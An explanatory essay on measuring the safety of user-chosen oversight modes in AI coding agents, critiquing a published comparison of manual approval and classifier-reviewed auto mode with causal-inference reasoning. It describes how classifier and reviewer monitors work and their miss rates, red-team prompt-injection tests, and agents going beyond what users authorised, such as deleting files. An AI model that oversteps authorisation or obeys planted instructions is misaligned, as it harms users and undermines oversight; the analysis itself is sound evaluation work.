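# Comparing the safety of AI oversight modes that users choose for themselves

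## What oversight modes are, and why it matters who chooses them

An AI coding agent is a program in which a language model works directly on a user's computer. It reads and edits files, runs commands and connects to the internet, often taking many steps after a single request. Two widely used examples are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A mistaken command can delete work, leak a password or break a service that customers depend on, so both products have oversight modes, which are settings that determine which actions the agent can take without asking and whether a person or a model reviews the rest.

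The obvious way to compare the safety of oversight modes is by harm rate, the number of harmful events divided by a stated unit of use, such as sessions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) includes such a comparison, in which serious unintended harm appeared in 6.3% of one set of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of sessions that a model had supervised. But users mostly pick their modes themselves, and people who pick different modes may be doing different work. A gap between two harm rates can therefore come from the modes, from the users and their tasks, or from both.

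### The modes in Claude Code and Codex

The table lists the main modes as the two companies document them. Claude Code also has a mode for automated scripts, which blocks any action that would otherwise need a permission prompt.

| Mode | What runs without review | Who decides on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: plan | Reading files | The user or a classifier, for commands; edits wait until the user approves the plan |
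| Claude Code: manual approval | Reading files in the project folder, and a few actions such as starting a helper agent | The user |
| Claude Code: accept edits | Reading and editing files, and common filesystem commands, in the project folder | The user |
| Claude Code: auto | Reading files, and editing them in the project folder | A classifier |
| Claude Code: bypass | Nearly everything | Nobody, apart from a few prompts that remain |
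| Codex: Default | Reading, editing and running commands inside a sandbox | The user |
| Codex: Auto-review | The same as in Default | A reviewer agent |
| Codex: Full Access | Everything, with no sandbox | Nobody |

In auto mode, a separate model called the classifier allows or blocks actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, each action goes through a fixed order of checks. The user's own rules come first, such as a rule that always allows one particular test command. Reads and ordinary edits in the project folder then go ahead, and the classifier reviews whatever is left. Auto mode also nudges the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, and it suspends any user rule broad enough to let arbitrary code through. A comparison with manual approval therefore measures the effect of these changes together with the change of reviewer.

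OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two separate controls in Codex. The sandbox, which the operating system enforces, limits which files the agent can change and normally blocks network access. The approval policy determines when Codex must ask before going past those limits. Auto-review changes only who answers these requests, which OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant".

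The reviewer sees few of the agent's actions because most stay inside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user in Default mode. The reviewer agent approved 713 of them and denied 7. After four of the denials Codex found a safer route, and after the other three it stopped to ask. Default and Auto-review therefore handle only about 7% of actions differently, and most of any difference in harm between the two modes has to come from those actions.

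Other products have adopted the same design. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, made its own version the default for new users. Cursor's classifier can open files in the project before it decides, whereas Anthropic's sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not what those commands return. Because model review differs between products, a result for one may not apply to another.

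### Who sets the mode

A Claude Code user can change mode mid-session with a keystroke, choose one at launch, or save a preference in a settings file. A prompt asking permission for a shell command can include an option to approve it and switch the session to auto mode, and approving a plan can also switch the session to auto mode. Bypass mode takes more deliberate effort, because the user has to enable it before the session starts and, the first time, accept responsibility for what happens. Administrators can set a starting mode for a whole organisation and can remove auto mode or bypass mode from the menu.

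Many users never choose a mode, so the default matters. When auto mode launched, manual approval was the default and auto mode was an optional preview for some customers, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic states that from version 2.1.283 onward, auto mode is the built-in default for interactive terminal sessions and sessions in the VS Code editor. Its users therefore now include everyone who never changed the settings, not only those who sought it out.

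Codex users switch modes with a menu or a typed command. In the desktop app, they must first turn on Auto-review and Full Access in the settings. The Default mode is always available, and OpenAI's *权限* (the Chinese edition of its permissions page) now labels it "Ask for approval". Organisations can disable modes in Codex too.

### One command in three modes

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to tidy up a project, and the agent decides to delete `old-reports`, a directory that existed before the session began.

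Under manual approval, Claude Code stops and shows the developer the command. The directory survives if the developer reads the prompt, realises what is in the directory and declines.

In auto mode, the command goes to the classifier unless one of the developer's own rules already covers it. Claude Code first checks whether the project contains work not yet committed to version control and passes the result to the classifier. By default, the classifier blocks the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. The developer can clear that block, but Anthropic requires a message that describes the exact action, such as "delete old-reports" rather than "tidy up the project". After a block, the agent looks for another way, perhaps moving the directory instead. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in the session, Claude Code goes back to asking the developer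 for approval.

In bypass mode the deletion simply runs.

The order of strictness depends on the command. If the agent had tried to delete the developer's entire home directory, manual approval and bypass mode would both have asked the developer (unless the developer had switched that prompt off in bypass mode), while auto mode would have left the decision to the classifier. The order also doesn't hold across products. Codex in its Default mode can delete `old-reports` without asking, because the directory is inside the sandbox. Codex's Default and Claude Code's manual approval therefore leave different decisions to the user.

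### Potential outcomes

Suppose the developer in this example was in a hurry and would have approved the deletion without reading it, while the classifier would have blocked it. Then auto mode would have prevented harm. This claim compares the same session under two modes, and causal inference has a notation for such comparisons.

The outcome Y is 1 if a session contains serious harm that the user did not ask for, and 0 if it does not. Each session has two potential outcomes: Y(auto), the value Y would take in auto mode, and Y(manual), the value it would take under manual approval. The statistician Jerzy Neyman introduced the idea of potential outcomes for field trials in agriculture in 1923, and Donald Rubin extended it in the 1970s to data that did not come from experiments. The effect of auto mode on the session, compared with manual approval, is Y(auto) − Y(manual). For the hurried developer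 it is 0 − 1 = −1, because auto mode avoids a harm. It is +1 where auto mode causes a harm that manual approval would have stopped, and 0 where the mode makes no difference.

Nobody can observe this effect for a single session. Once the developer has run it in auto mode, we learn Y(auto) but not Y(manual), and no later session will have the same files, request and developer in the same mood. So evidence about modes has to come from averages over groups.

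Using this notation also requires specifying the version and configuration of auto mode, because Y(auto) may differ between them. Anthropic's documentation lists new default blocks in seven releases between versions 2.1.195 and 2.1.261, and users and administrators can add their own rules. Sessions that switch modes halfway also need a convention, such as counting them under the mode in which they started.

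### Splitting the observed gap in two

Let E stand for an average, and let the bar mean "among sessions that ran in". E[Y | auto] is then the share of auto mode sessions with serious unintended harm, which a company can compute from its records if it detects harm reliably. The observed gap between the two modes is

E[Y | auto] − E[Y | manual].

Sessions that ran in auto mode reveal their Y(auto), and sessions that ran under manual approval reveal their Y(manual), so the same gap equals

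E[Y(auto) | auto] − E[Y(manual) | manual].

Now subtract and add one quantity, E[Y(manual) | auto]. This is the harm rate that the auto mode sessions would have had if their users had worked under manual approval instead. The gap becomes

E[Y | auto] − E[Y | manual] = E[Y(auto) − Y(manual) | auto] + (E[Y(manual) | auto] − E[Y(manual) | manual]).

The first term on the right is the effect of the mode on the sessions whose users chose auto. The second, in round brackets, is the baseline difference, which is the gap in harm that would exist between the two groups even if everyone had used manual approval. It does not depend on how well the classifier works. We cannot tell from the logs alone how much of an observed gap belongs to each term, because E[Y(manual) | auto] describes sessions that never took place.

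The observed gap in harm rates between modes can be badly misleading, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that under manual approval 1% of routine sessions and 9% of production sessions (those that touch systems real customers use) end in serious harm, and that auto mode raises both rates by half a percentage point. Suppose too that production work makes up half of the manual sessions but only a tenth of the auto mode sessions. The overall harm rate is then 5.0% for manual approval and 2.3% for auto mode, but the auto mode sessions would have had a rate of 1.8% under manual approval. The observed gap of −2.7 points is the sum of auto mode's effect, +0.5, and a baseline difference of −3.2 between the two sets of sessions. Auto mode's overall rate is less than half that of manual approval even though it increases harm in both kinds of work.

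The baseline difference could equally be in the opposite direction. Anthropic recommends manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code, which would raise the baseline for manual sessions. It recommends auto mode for long tasks, which have more steps at which something can go wrong. Which effect is larger is an empirical question, and the answer could differ for each pair of modes.

### Confounding and two other problems

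The kind of work is a confounder in this example, meaning that it affects both which mode people use and how likely harm is. A trait that affects only one of the two creates no baseline difference by itself. An example is a preference for keyboard shortcuts that leads some people to switch modes more often.

Economists often call the baseline difference "selection bias", which is easily confused with a separate problem, selection into the data. Selection into the data occurs when a session's chance of entering the dataset depends on both its mode and whether harm occurred. For example, a safety pipeline might select manual sessions only after a visible accident, but auto mode sessions whenever the classifier blocks something. The auto mode sessions in the dataset would then show harm less often, even if the two modes were equally safe.

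Measurement error occurs when a session is in the dataset but its recorded outcome is wrong. For example, a grader that counts every command the user approved as one the user asked for would miss unintended harm under manual approval, making that mode look safer than it is.

### What randomisation does

Suppose a company assigned each session to auto mode or manual approval by coin toss, and users stayed in the mode they were assigned. The toss is unrelated to the stakes of the work, the developer's skill or anything else about the session, so the two groups would have the same harm rate on average if both worked under manual approval. The baseline difference is therefore zero (E[Y(manual) | auto] = E[Y(manual) | manual]), and the remaining gap in harm rates is the effect of the mode. Because each group is a random sample of the same sessions, this is the effect across all sessions in the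 trial, not only for people who would have picked auto mode.

The main advantage of random assignment over statistical adjustment is that it also balances confounders nobody recorded. For example, how carefully a developer reads prompts probably affects both the choice of mode and the risk of harm, but no log captures it well.

A coin toss balances the groups only on average. In any one trial, chance may put more production work in one group than in the other. The typical size of this imbalance shrinks with the square root of the number of sessions, so a hundred times as many sessions cut it to about a tenth. The balance also applies only to the groups as they were assigned. If cautious users in the auto mode group switch back to manual approval, and the company compares sessions by the mode people actually used, a baseline difference can return. A coin toss also doesn't correct for a pipeline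 that selects sessions differently in each mode, or a grader that misreads sessions from one mode.

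## A published comparison of manual approval and auto mode

Anthropic published the figures of 6.3% and 2.4% on 7 August 2026, in the post announcing that auto mode would become the default on several plans. They come from ordinary work, in which people had chosen a mode or kept the one they started with, and not from a randomised trial, so the gap may include a baseline difference. The figures also cover only sessions that an automated safety pipeline had flagged for review. Without knowing how often the pipeline flags sessions in each mode, we can't tell which mode has the lower harm rate overall.

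### How Anthropic made the comparison

Anthropic took flagged sessions from May and June 2026 and kept only those from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data for training and analysis. A model then regraded each session on two scales from 0 to 10.

One scale measured the severity of harm. A fully reversible action inside the local workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file, scores 0. Deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code, scores 10. The other scale measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. This let Anthropic set aside cases where the agent may have done serious harm but had not overstepped, such as deleting a production table because a developer told it to.

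At severity 7 or above, 6.3% of flagged manual approval sessions contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions, a ratio of about 2.6. Anthropic adds that the gap held at every severity level it tested, so the result does not depend on using 7 as the cut-off. This is weaker support than several separate studies would be, because every level draws on the same flagged sessions. If the pipeline selected sessions differently in the two modes, the distortion could appear at every level.

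### The company's case

Anthropic tested whether auto mode is at least as safe as an average user clicking through permission prompts, and it had reasons to doubt how carefully the average user reads them. People approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts probably concern harmless commands, but the contrast suggests that people read plans more closely than prompts.

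Many users had also weakened manual approval in their settings. By June 2026, about 48% of active command-line users had a standing rule that let the agent run almost any code without asking. Auto mode suspends such rules, but a session in the manual group could include many commands that nobody looked at. This difference may explain some of the gap. The comparison is fair if the aim is to compare the modes as people actually use them, but it is weaker evidence about whether the classifier has better judgement than a person who reads the prompt.

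Besides the production analysis, the evidence included a controlled study of 1,053 paid testers, in which the classifier blocked far more dangerous commands than the testers did. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, tried 720 times to hijack Claude models in auto mode by planting instructions in material they would read, and never succeeded.

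The Apollo and Trajectory Labs tests did not include manual approval, so they can't show whether it is safer than auto mode. The Trajectory Labs result also provides little evidence of how much the classifier itself helps, since only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models in bypass mode. Of the evidence in the post, only the production analysis compares harm in real work under manual approval and auto mode.

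Anthropic's claim that auto mode is safer concerns typical users, and the company still recommends manual approval for sensitive work. Its earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported that the classifier had missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent went beyond what the user had authorised. The article called switching from manual approval to auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. Auto mode could therefore lower the average harm rate while increasing harm among the most careful users.

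### What Anthropic did not publish

The post gives the two percentages without several things that a reader would need to interpret them:

- the number of flagged sessions in each mode, and how many contained harm
- confidence intervals, or any other measure of sampling error
- the share of all sessions that the pipeline flagged in each mode, and what triggers a flag
- any adjustment for differences in users, tasks, subscription plans or models
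- the point on the second scale at which an action counts as explicitly requested
- the treatment of sessions that changed mode partway through
- a figure for bypass mode, in which 25% of interactive sessions start

The missing sample sizes matter because the same percentages can come from very different amounts of evidence. Eight harmful sessions out of 127 under manual approval and three out of 127 in auto mode would round to 6.3% and 2.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about −1 to +9 percentage points, which includes no difference. But 800 and 300 harmful sessions out of 12,700 in each mode would give the same percentages, with an interval of roughly 3.4 to 4.4 points. Claude Code has enough users that the larger numbers seem more plausible to start with. Still, the analysis kept only flagged sessions from consenting accounts, and the post doesn't show how many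 remained.

A large sample would not fix the problem with flagging, though.

### From flagged sessions to all sessions

The published percentages give the probability that a session flagged by the pipeline contains serious unintended harm. Someone choosing a mode wants to know how likely such harm is in any session, flagged or not. To calculate that from the published percentages, we need the flagging rate, which is the share of all sessions in a mode that the pipeline flags.

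Assume for now that the pipeline catches every session with serious unintended harm, so that unflagged sessions contain none. Then, for each mode,

harm per session = flagging rate × share of flagged sessions with harm.

Write f(auto) and f(manual) for the two flagging rates. Auto mode has the higher harm rate per session whenever f(auto) × 2.4% is greater than f(manual) × 6.3%, which means whenever

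f(auto) / f(manual) > 6.3 / 2.4 ≈ 2.6.

The order of the two modes reverses if the pipeline flags auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. The table applies the published percentages to invented flagging rates.

| Manual sessions flagged | Auto mode sessions flagged | Harmful sessions per 10,000, manual | Harmful sessions per 10,000, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 12.6 | 4.8 |
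| 1% | 2.625% | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 1% | 4% | 6.3 | 9.6 |
| 4% | 1% | 25.2 | 2.4 |

When the pipeline flags both modes at the same rate, the ratio of their harm rates is the same across all sessions as among flagged sessions. In the third row, the pipeline flags auto mode sessions more often, and many of the extra flagged sessions are harmless. Harm is therefore much rarer among auto mode's flagged sessions than among manual approval's, even though auto mode causes about 1.5 times as much harm overall. In the last row, the pipeline flags manual sessions more often, and manual approval has more than ten times the harm rate of auto mode.

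Session length is one reason to think a difference of 2.6 times is realistic. If a pipeline flags any session that contains at least one suspicious action, longer sessions will be flagged more often. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a companion article on the company's site, reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. That figure does not measure session length, but auto mode does suit long tasks. The classifier's own blocks might also trigger flags. At Gusto, a software company that Vorwerck describes, roughly 10% of session transcripts since mid-May contained a block. If blocks triggered flags, the flagged auto mode sessions would include many in which the classifier had already prevented the harm, so the share with actual harm would be low.

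On the other hand, if the classifier works, a pipeline that responds mainly to completed harm would flag fewer auto mode sessions, and the published ratio would understate the benefit of auto mode. The post does not describe the pipeline, so I can't tell from it which of these accounts is more likely. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* mentions conversations "flagged for safety review" in connection with enforcing the company's usage policy, but it may refer to a different system.

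Knowing the flagging rates would not be enough to compare the modes if the pipeline misses some harm. Let s be the share of harmful sessions that the pipeline catches in a given mode. The harm rate is then the flagging rate times the published share, divided by s. In another invented example, the pipeline flags 2% of sessions in both modes but catches 90% of harmful manual sessions and only 30% of harmful auto mode sessions. The harm rates are then 14 per 10,000 sessions in manual mode and 16 per 10,000 in auto mode, so auto mode is again slightly worse. Anthropic could resolve most of this uncertainty by publishing the flagging rate for each mode and grading a random sample of unflagged sessions.

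### Differences between the two groups

Even a complete count of harm would not remove the baseline difference. Most accounts in the sample probably belonged to individual subscribers. Anthropic's *Data usage* explains that Free, Pro and Max users can choose whether the company uses their data to improve its models. The company does not train on business customers' code unless they opt in, for example through a partner programme.

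Auto mode was new for individual subscribers, and access to it depended on their plan and model. Subscribers to Max, the more expensive plan, could use it with the Opus 4.7 model from 16 April 2026, according to Anthropic's changelog. Pro subscribers got it only in the week of 18 May, according to Anthropic's *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026*. So for more than two weeks of the study period, a Pro subscriber's session could enter the manual group but not the auto mode group. In the last week of May, Anthropic made a newer model, Opus 4.8, the default on Max and several business plans.

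The auto mode sessions may therefore have come disproportionately from Max subscribers using stronger models. A stronger model might make fewer serious mistakes under any mode, which would make auto mode look safer than it is. But people who pay for Max may give the agent longer and riskier jobs, which would make auto mode look less safe than it is. Anthropic reports no breakdown by plan or model, so we don't know which effect was larger.

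The work probably differed too. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, told Vorwerck that he prefers auto mode to permission prompts, but switches out of it for sessions that touch production infrastructure, where he uses accept edits mode and checks each tool call by hand. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses auto mode for all his own coding, but switches back when Claude reviews a colleague's code for him.

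Anthropic chose which customers to feature, so these examples don't show how common the habit is. But the habit is directly relevant to the headline figure, because severity 7 means harm at the level of a production system. If many people do as Kunsman does, and the analysis counted accept edits sessions as manual, the manual group had more opportunities for the kind of harm that the 6.3% measures.

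### How others reported the figures

Anthropic's post mentions the flagged sessions in the sentence before the two percentages, but not in the sentence that contains them, so anyone who quotes only the second sentence leaves out the denominator. The summary points at the top of one trade-press article left it out, reporting serious unintended harm in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% with auto mode. The body of the article did refer to flagged sessions.

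Without that word, readers would think that about one manual session in sixteen involved unrequested harm as serious as damaging a production database. If the pipeline flags 1% of manual sessions and catches all such harm, the true figure is about one in 1,600.

Other coverage was more careful. Vonk (2026), in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, reported the severity threshold and that the sessions had been flagged for review. He also repeated the company's warning that people who actually check every command lose something by switching to auto mode.

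Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, responded on his blog the day after the announcement. He accepted that constant approval requests wear people down and that auto mode is a better solution. He also wrote that he would like "more independent confirmation" that auto mode resists prompt injection, the planting of malicious instructions in content that an agent reads. His example was a software package whose instructions tell the agent to run a second package, which then steals data. He did not discuss the production comparison. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an outside evaluation of the classifier, did not discuss it either. That evaluation used deliberately ambiguous requests and found a higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported.

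An outside team would find it harder to confirm the production figures than to run a second round of attacks. It can build its own test cases, but only Anthropic has the session records and knows how its pipeline selected them.

### The pull-request figure

In the same post, Anthropic reports that auto mode users on the Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review). The post does not specify whose output or which period it used as the baseline.

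If the baseline is colleagues who kept manual approval, this is another comparison between people who chose different modes. Developers who already rely heavily on agents have the most to gain from fewer prompts, and they may well have shipped more code anyway. Zhou at Nuro, for example, had started building his own tool to approve routine actions automatically before auto mode existed, and he now usually runs three or four sessions in parallel. Even under manual approval, he would probably have shipped more than a colleague who opens Claude Code twice a week.

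If the baseline is instead the same developers' output before they adopted auto mode, their stable habits can't explain the increase. But other changes over the same months, such as the arrival of a better model, could explain part of it.

The pull-request figure comes from business plans, while the harm figures probably come mostly from individual subscribers, so the two results may describe largely different people. Together, they therefore don't establish that auto mode gives the same users 25% more output with less than half the harm.

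## Decide which effect to estimate

The claim that auto mode is safer than manual approval can mean at least three things, and one can be true while another is false. Researchers therefore need to define their estimand, the exact effect they want to measure, by specifying the population, the alternatives, the outcome and the period.

### Three effects that can disagree

If every session used auto mode instead of manual approval, the harm rate would change by E[Y(auto) − Y(manual)], averaged over all sessions. An unqualified claim that one mode is safer is a claim about this effect. An administrator who plans to allow only one mode needs to know the same effect for their own organisation's sessions.

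Advice to people who already use auto mode depends on a narrower average, E[Y(auto) − Y(manual) | auto], which covers only the sessions whose users chose auto mode. If that average is negative, these users are typically better off keeping auto mode. Advice to people who use manual approval depends on the same difference averaged over their sessions, and that average could have the opposite sign.

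A company choosing a default mode needs to compare the harm under each of two defaults, with everyone still free to switch. Many people would use the same mode under either default, so the company's choice doesn't affect them.

The invented figures below show how far apart the answers can be.

| Users | Share of sessions | Harm rate, manual approval | Harm rate, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose auto mode | 30% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
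| Keep whatever the default is | 50% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Always choose manual approval | 20% | 1.0% | 4.0% |

If every session ran in auto mode, the overall harm rate would be 1.5%, compared with 1.3% if every session ran under manual approval. But auto mode halves the harm rate for people who always choose it. Changing the default from manual approval to auto mode affects only people who use whichever mode is the default, and lowers the overall rate from 1.0% to 0.9%. The company would be right to change the default and to advise its existing auto mode users to stay, but wrong to claim that auto mode is safer across all users. The estimates conflict because of the people who always choose manual approval, who perhaps work on production systems and read every prompt. Auto mode would quadruple their harm rate, but they avoid it under either default.

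The average effect on auto mode users also depends on who is using auto mode. Before the change of default, it is −1.0 percentage points. Afterwards the middle group joins them, and the average shrinks to −0.5 points although the classifier is the same. Anthropic's production figures predate the new default, which took effect on 14 August 2026, so even a perfect estimate for the earlier auto mode users might not apply to the people whom the new default moved to auto mode.

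A real change of default can include more than a new setting. Anthropic told users who had set a different default that they might get a one-time prompt asking whether to switch, so the effect of the launch includes the effect of that prompt. The launch effect is also averaged over everyone, including people who never changed mode, so it is smaller than the complier effect on those who did.

### Write down the trial, then imitate it

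Medical researchers often have to study drugs using records of patients who chose their own treatment. In *Using Big Data to Emulate a Target Trial*, Hernán and Robins (2016) recommend that researchers first write the protocol of the randomised trial they would have liked to run, called the target trial. The researchers then imitate each part of it as closely as the records allow, which is called target trial emulation.

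Writing the protocol forces researchers to make decisions that are otherwise easy to leave vague, and mistakes in these decisions are common. *Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions* (Hansford, McAuley and Cashin, 2025) reports that, in a representative sample of 200 observational drug studies published in 2022, 70% had at least one bias that came from the design. The TARGET statement, a 2025 reporting guideline, responds to such problems. Its 21-item checklist, set out by Cashin, Hansford and colleagues in *Transparent Reporting of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial*, places the specification of the trial beside its imitation so that readers can see where the two differ. The guideline also advises against the phrase "emulated trial", which could make readers think that someone randomised the treatment.

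Here is how such a protocol might look for manual approval against auto mode. The specific choices, such as 28 days, are only examples.

| Component | The trial one would run | Its imitation with logs |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Active users who can use auto mode but have not done so in the past 60 days | The same, using plan, model and mode history |
| Alternatives | Start using auto mode, including its fallback to manual approval; or continue with manual approval, including the user's existing rules | The same, with the product version recorded |
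| Assignment | A coin toss, whose result users know | The starting mode of the user's first session that week, with adjustment for recorded differences between users |
| Follow-up | From assignment until 28 days later | From the start of that first session until 28 days later |
| Outcome | Serious harms that the user did not request | The same, graded in a random sample of sessions, whether or not a pipeline flagged them |
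| Effect | The difference between the groups as assigned, and the difference if everyone had kept to their assigned mode | The nearest equivalents of both |
| Analysis | Compare harms per user | The same after adjustment, allowing for users who enter in more than one week |

A user who stays with manual approval for ten weeks is eligible ten times. The analyst can start a trial in one of those weeks or a new trial in each. If the user later moves to auto mode, the trials they began under manual approval still count in the manual group for the first effect, as they would if the mode had been assigned at random.

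Eligibility criteria can only use what the analyst could have known at the start. Hernán and Robins warn against restrictions based on later events, because a real trial could not apply them when it enrolled people. Anthropic's comparison includes such a restriction, to sessions that the pipeline flagged. The pipeline flags a session only after it has begun in some mode, so a trial could not select flagged sessions and then assign their modes.

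Stricter eligibility makes the comparison cleaner but narrows the group it describes. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. If an analyst excluded them to study only people who had never loosened manual approval, the estimate would apply only to an unusually cautious minority.

Emulating a target trial does not remove confounding by traits that are not recorded in the logs, such as how carefully people read prompts. A completed TARGET checklist also does not show that a study is of high quality, and *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* cautions against using the checklist to score a study's risk of bias.

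### Time zero and long-standing users

Time zero is when follow-up starts. In a trial, it coincides with assignment. With logs, comparing current users of auto mode with current users of manual approval may leave out people who had an early accident in auto mode and stopped using it.

Suppose 1,000 people start using auto mode (the numbers are again invented). The chance of serious harm is 20% a month for the 200 who do risky work and 1% for the other 800. Anyone who suffers harm goes back to manual approval. In the first month 48 people suffer harm, a rate of 4.8%. By the sixth month most of the people with risky work have left, and the rate among those who remain is about 2.5%, even though auto mode has not become any safer. The people who left have also taken their risky work into the manual group, which makes manual approval look worse.

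The choice of comparison mattered in studies of hormone therapy for menopause. Women took oestrogen, often combined with progestin, to relieve symptoms, and observational studies suggested that it also protected the heart. In *A Prospective, Observational Study of Postmenopausal Hormone Therapy*, Grodstein, Manson and colleagues followed 70,533 women in the Nurses' Health Study between 1976 and 1996. After adjustment for age, smoking, weight and other risk factors, the risk of a major coronary event among current users was 0.61 times that among women who had never used hormones, and 0.64 times for users of the combined therapy.

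The Women's Health Initiative then randomly assigned 16,608 women to the combined therapy or a placebo. Its first results, in *Risks and benefits of estrogen plus progestin in healthy postmenopausal women* (2002), instead showed a higher rate of coronary heart disease in the hormone group. The hazard ratio (the rate in the hormone group divided by the rate in the placebo group) was 1.29, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.02 to 1.63, or seven extra cases per 10,000 women per year. *Estrogen plus Progestin and the Risk of Coronary Heart Disease* (Manson, Hsia and colleagues, 2003) reports the final results, in which the ratio was 1.24 overall but 1.81 in the first year.

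A comparison of current users with never-users can easily miss harm in the first year of use. Grodstein and colleagues classified each woman for a whole two-year period by her answers at its start. If a woman first took hormones soon after one questionnaire and had a heart attack before the next, they counted the heart attack among never-users and excluded her from later periods. The women who entered the analysis as current users had therefore already been through their first months on the therapy without a heart attack. Grodstein and colleagues acknowledged that they had limited ability to measure effects in those months.

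Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008), in *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, reanalysed the Nurses' Health Study as a sequence of trials, each comparing women who started the combined therapy with eligible women who did not. The hazard ratio was now 1.42 for the first two years and 0.96 for the whole follow-up, so the apparent protection had gone. Both confidence intervals include 1, so the reanalysis by itself would be weak evidence of early harm, but its estimates are close to those from the randomised trial.

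Hernán and colleagues attributed most of the remaining difference from the trial to how long the women were followed and how long ago menopause had begun. Their estimate was 0.84 for women within ten years of menopause and 1.12 for the others, although chance could explain the gap between these two groups. An average for auto mode could likewise depend on the mix of newcomers and experienced developers, so the estimand should specify the population.

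Even the randomised trial produced several estimates. The ratio of 1.24 compares women by the treatment they were assigned, but 42% of the hormone group stopped taking the pills at some point. When Manson and colleagues stopped counting events six months after a woman departed from her assigned treatment, the ratio rose to 1.50. A later reanalysis put it at 2.36 for continuous use during the first two years, according to I.M. Matters' *Combination hormones for menopause don't reduce CHD risk* (2010). From the sixth year onward, the ratio was 0.70. Manson and colleagues warned that this apparent benefit could be an artefact, because the most susceptible women in the hormone group might already have had their heart attacks.

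A study of modes should therefore count harm from the day people start using a mode, and report the running total as well as the monthly rate among those who stay. A falling monthly rate could mean that users are learning to work safely with the classifier, or only that those who had been harmed have stopped using the mode.

Now that auto mode is the default, many new users will never have worked any other way, and few people will start it after a period of manual approval. For such cases, Hernán, Sauer and colleagues (2016), in *Specifying a target trial prevents immortal time bias and other self-inflicted injuries*, suggest a different target trial, which compares current users who stop with those who continue. For auto mode, time zero would be the session in which a user either returns to manual approval or carries on. The result would be useful for advising current users, but it could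 differ from the effect of starting auto mode.

### Sessions that change mode

Users can change modes after time zero, and Claude Code also returns to manual approval by itself when the classifier reaches its limit on blocked actions. According to Claude Almanac's *auto mode*, an unofficial guide, auto mode resumes once the user approves the blocked action. Sessions that end under manual approval after a fallback are therefore mostly those in which the user refused the action, gave up or decided to keep control.

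These are some of the hardest auto mode sessions, and labelling each session by its final mode moves them into the manual group. In an invented example, 1,000 sessions start in each mode, with the same mix of work and 20 harmful sessions in each group. In 50 of the auto mode sessions, the classifier reaches its limit and the user finishes the job under manual approval. Ten of those 50 are harmful, with the harm occurring before the fallback in six and after it in four. Every session lasts an hour, and in those 50 the last 12 minutes are under manual approval. The table compares three labelling rules on these sessions.

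| Rule | Auto mode | Manual approval |
|---|---|---|
| Starting mode | 20 harms per 1,000 sessions | 20 harms per 1,000 sessions |
| Final mode | 10.5 harms per 1,000 sessions | 28.6 harms per 1,000 sessions |
| Mode at the time of harm, divided by time in each mode | 16.2 harms per 1,000 hours | 23.8 harms per 1,000 hours |

Starting in auto mode made no difference to harm, but labelling by final mode makes manual approval look 2.7 times as dangerous as auto mode. That ratio is slightly larger than the one in Anthropic's comparison.

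Labelling sessions by starting mode is best for decisions about defaults and for advice on which mode to start in. It attributes everything that follows to that choice, including the fallback. If a developer returns from lunch to a permission prompt, has lost track of the task and approves something disastrous, that harm is a consequence of having started in auto mode. The analyst needs to check why a session started in a given mode, because Claude Code starts a session under manual approval if the user's settings call for auto mode but it is unavailable, such as when the model doesn't support it. The protocol above excludes these sessions by requiring that auto mode be available.

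This rule dilutes the difference between the two groups when many users switch modes. If half of all users switch within minutes, the groups end up working in much the same way. The smaller difference is the right estimate of the effect of setting a default, but it can hide a large difference between the reviewers.

Recording the mode at the time of harm helps engineers find out which reviewer let an action through. It is less suitable for comparing how safe the modes are overall, because people may switch to manual approval just before the dangerous part of a job. A script that the classifier allowed could also delete data an hour later, after the user has changed mode, and the harm would then be recorded under a mode that didn't allow the script. To compare rates, researchers also need to divide the harms in each mode by its use, usually measured as time spent or number of actions taken.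 Clock time can mislead, because the hours an agent spends waiting for an answer to a permission prompt count as manual approval.

Labeling each session by the mode that took up most of it can make auto mode look safer than it is. Suppose developers tend to begin under manual approval and switch to auto mode after ten minutes. If something goes badly wrong in the fifth minute and the developer ends the session, the session counts as manual. Every session that counts as auto mode has got through its first ten minutes without such a disaster. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias because, in medical studies, the patients in one group cannot, by definition, have died during the early period. The same bias appears if an analyst defines "auto mode users" as people who ran at least twenty auto mode sessions in a month, since someone who lost a database in the third session and switched back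 to manual approval would not qualify.

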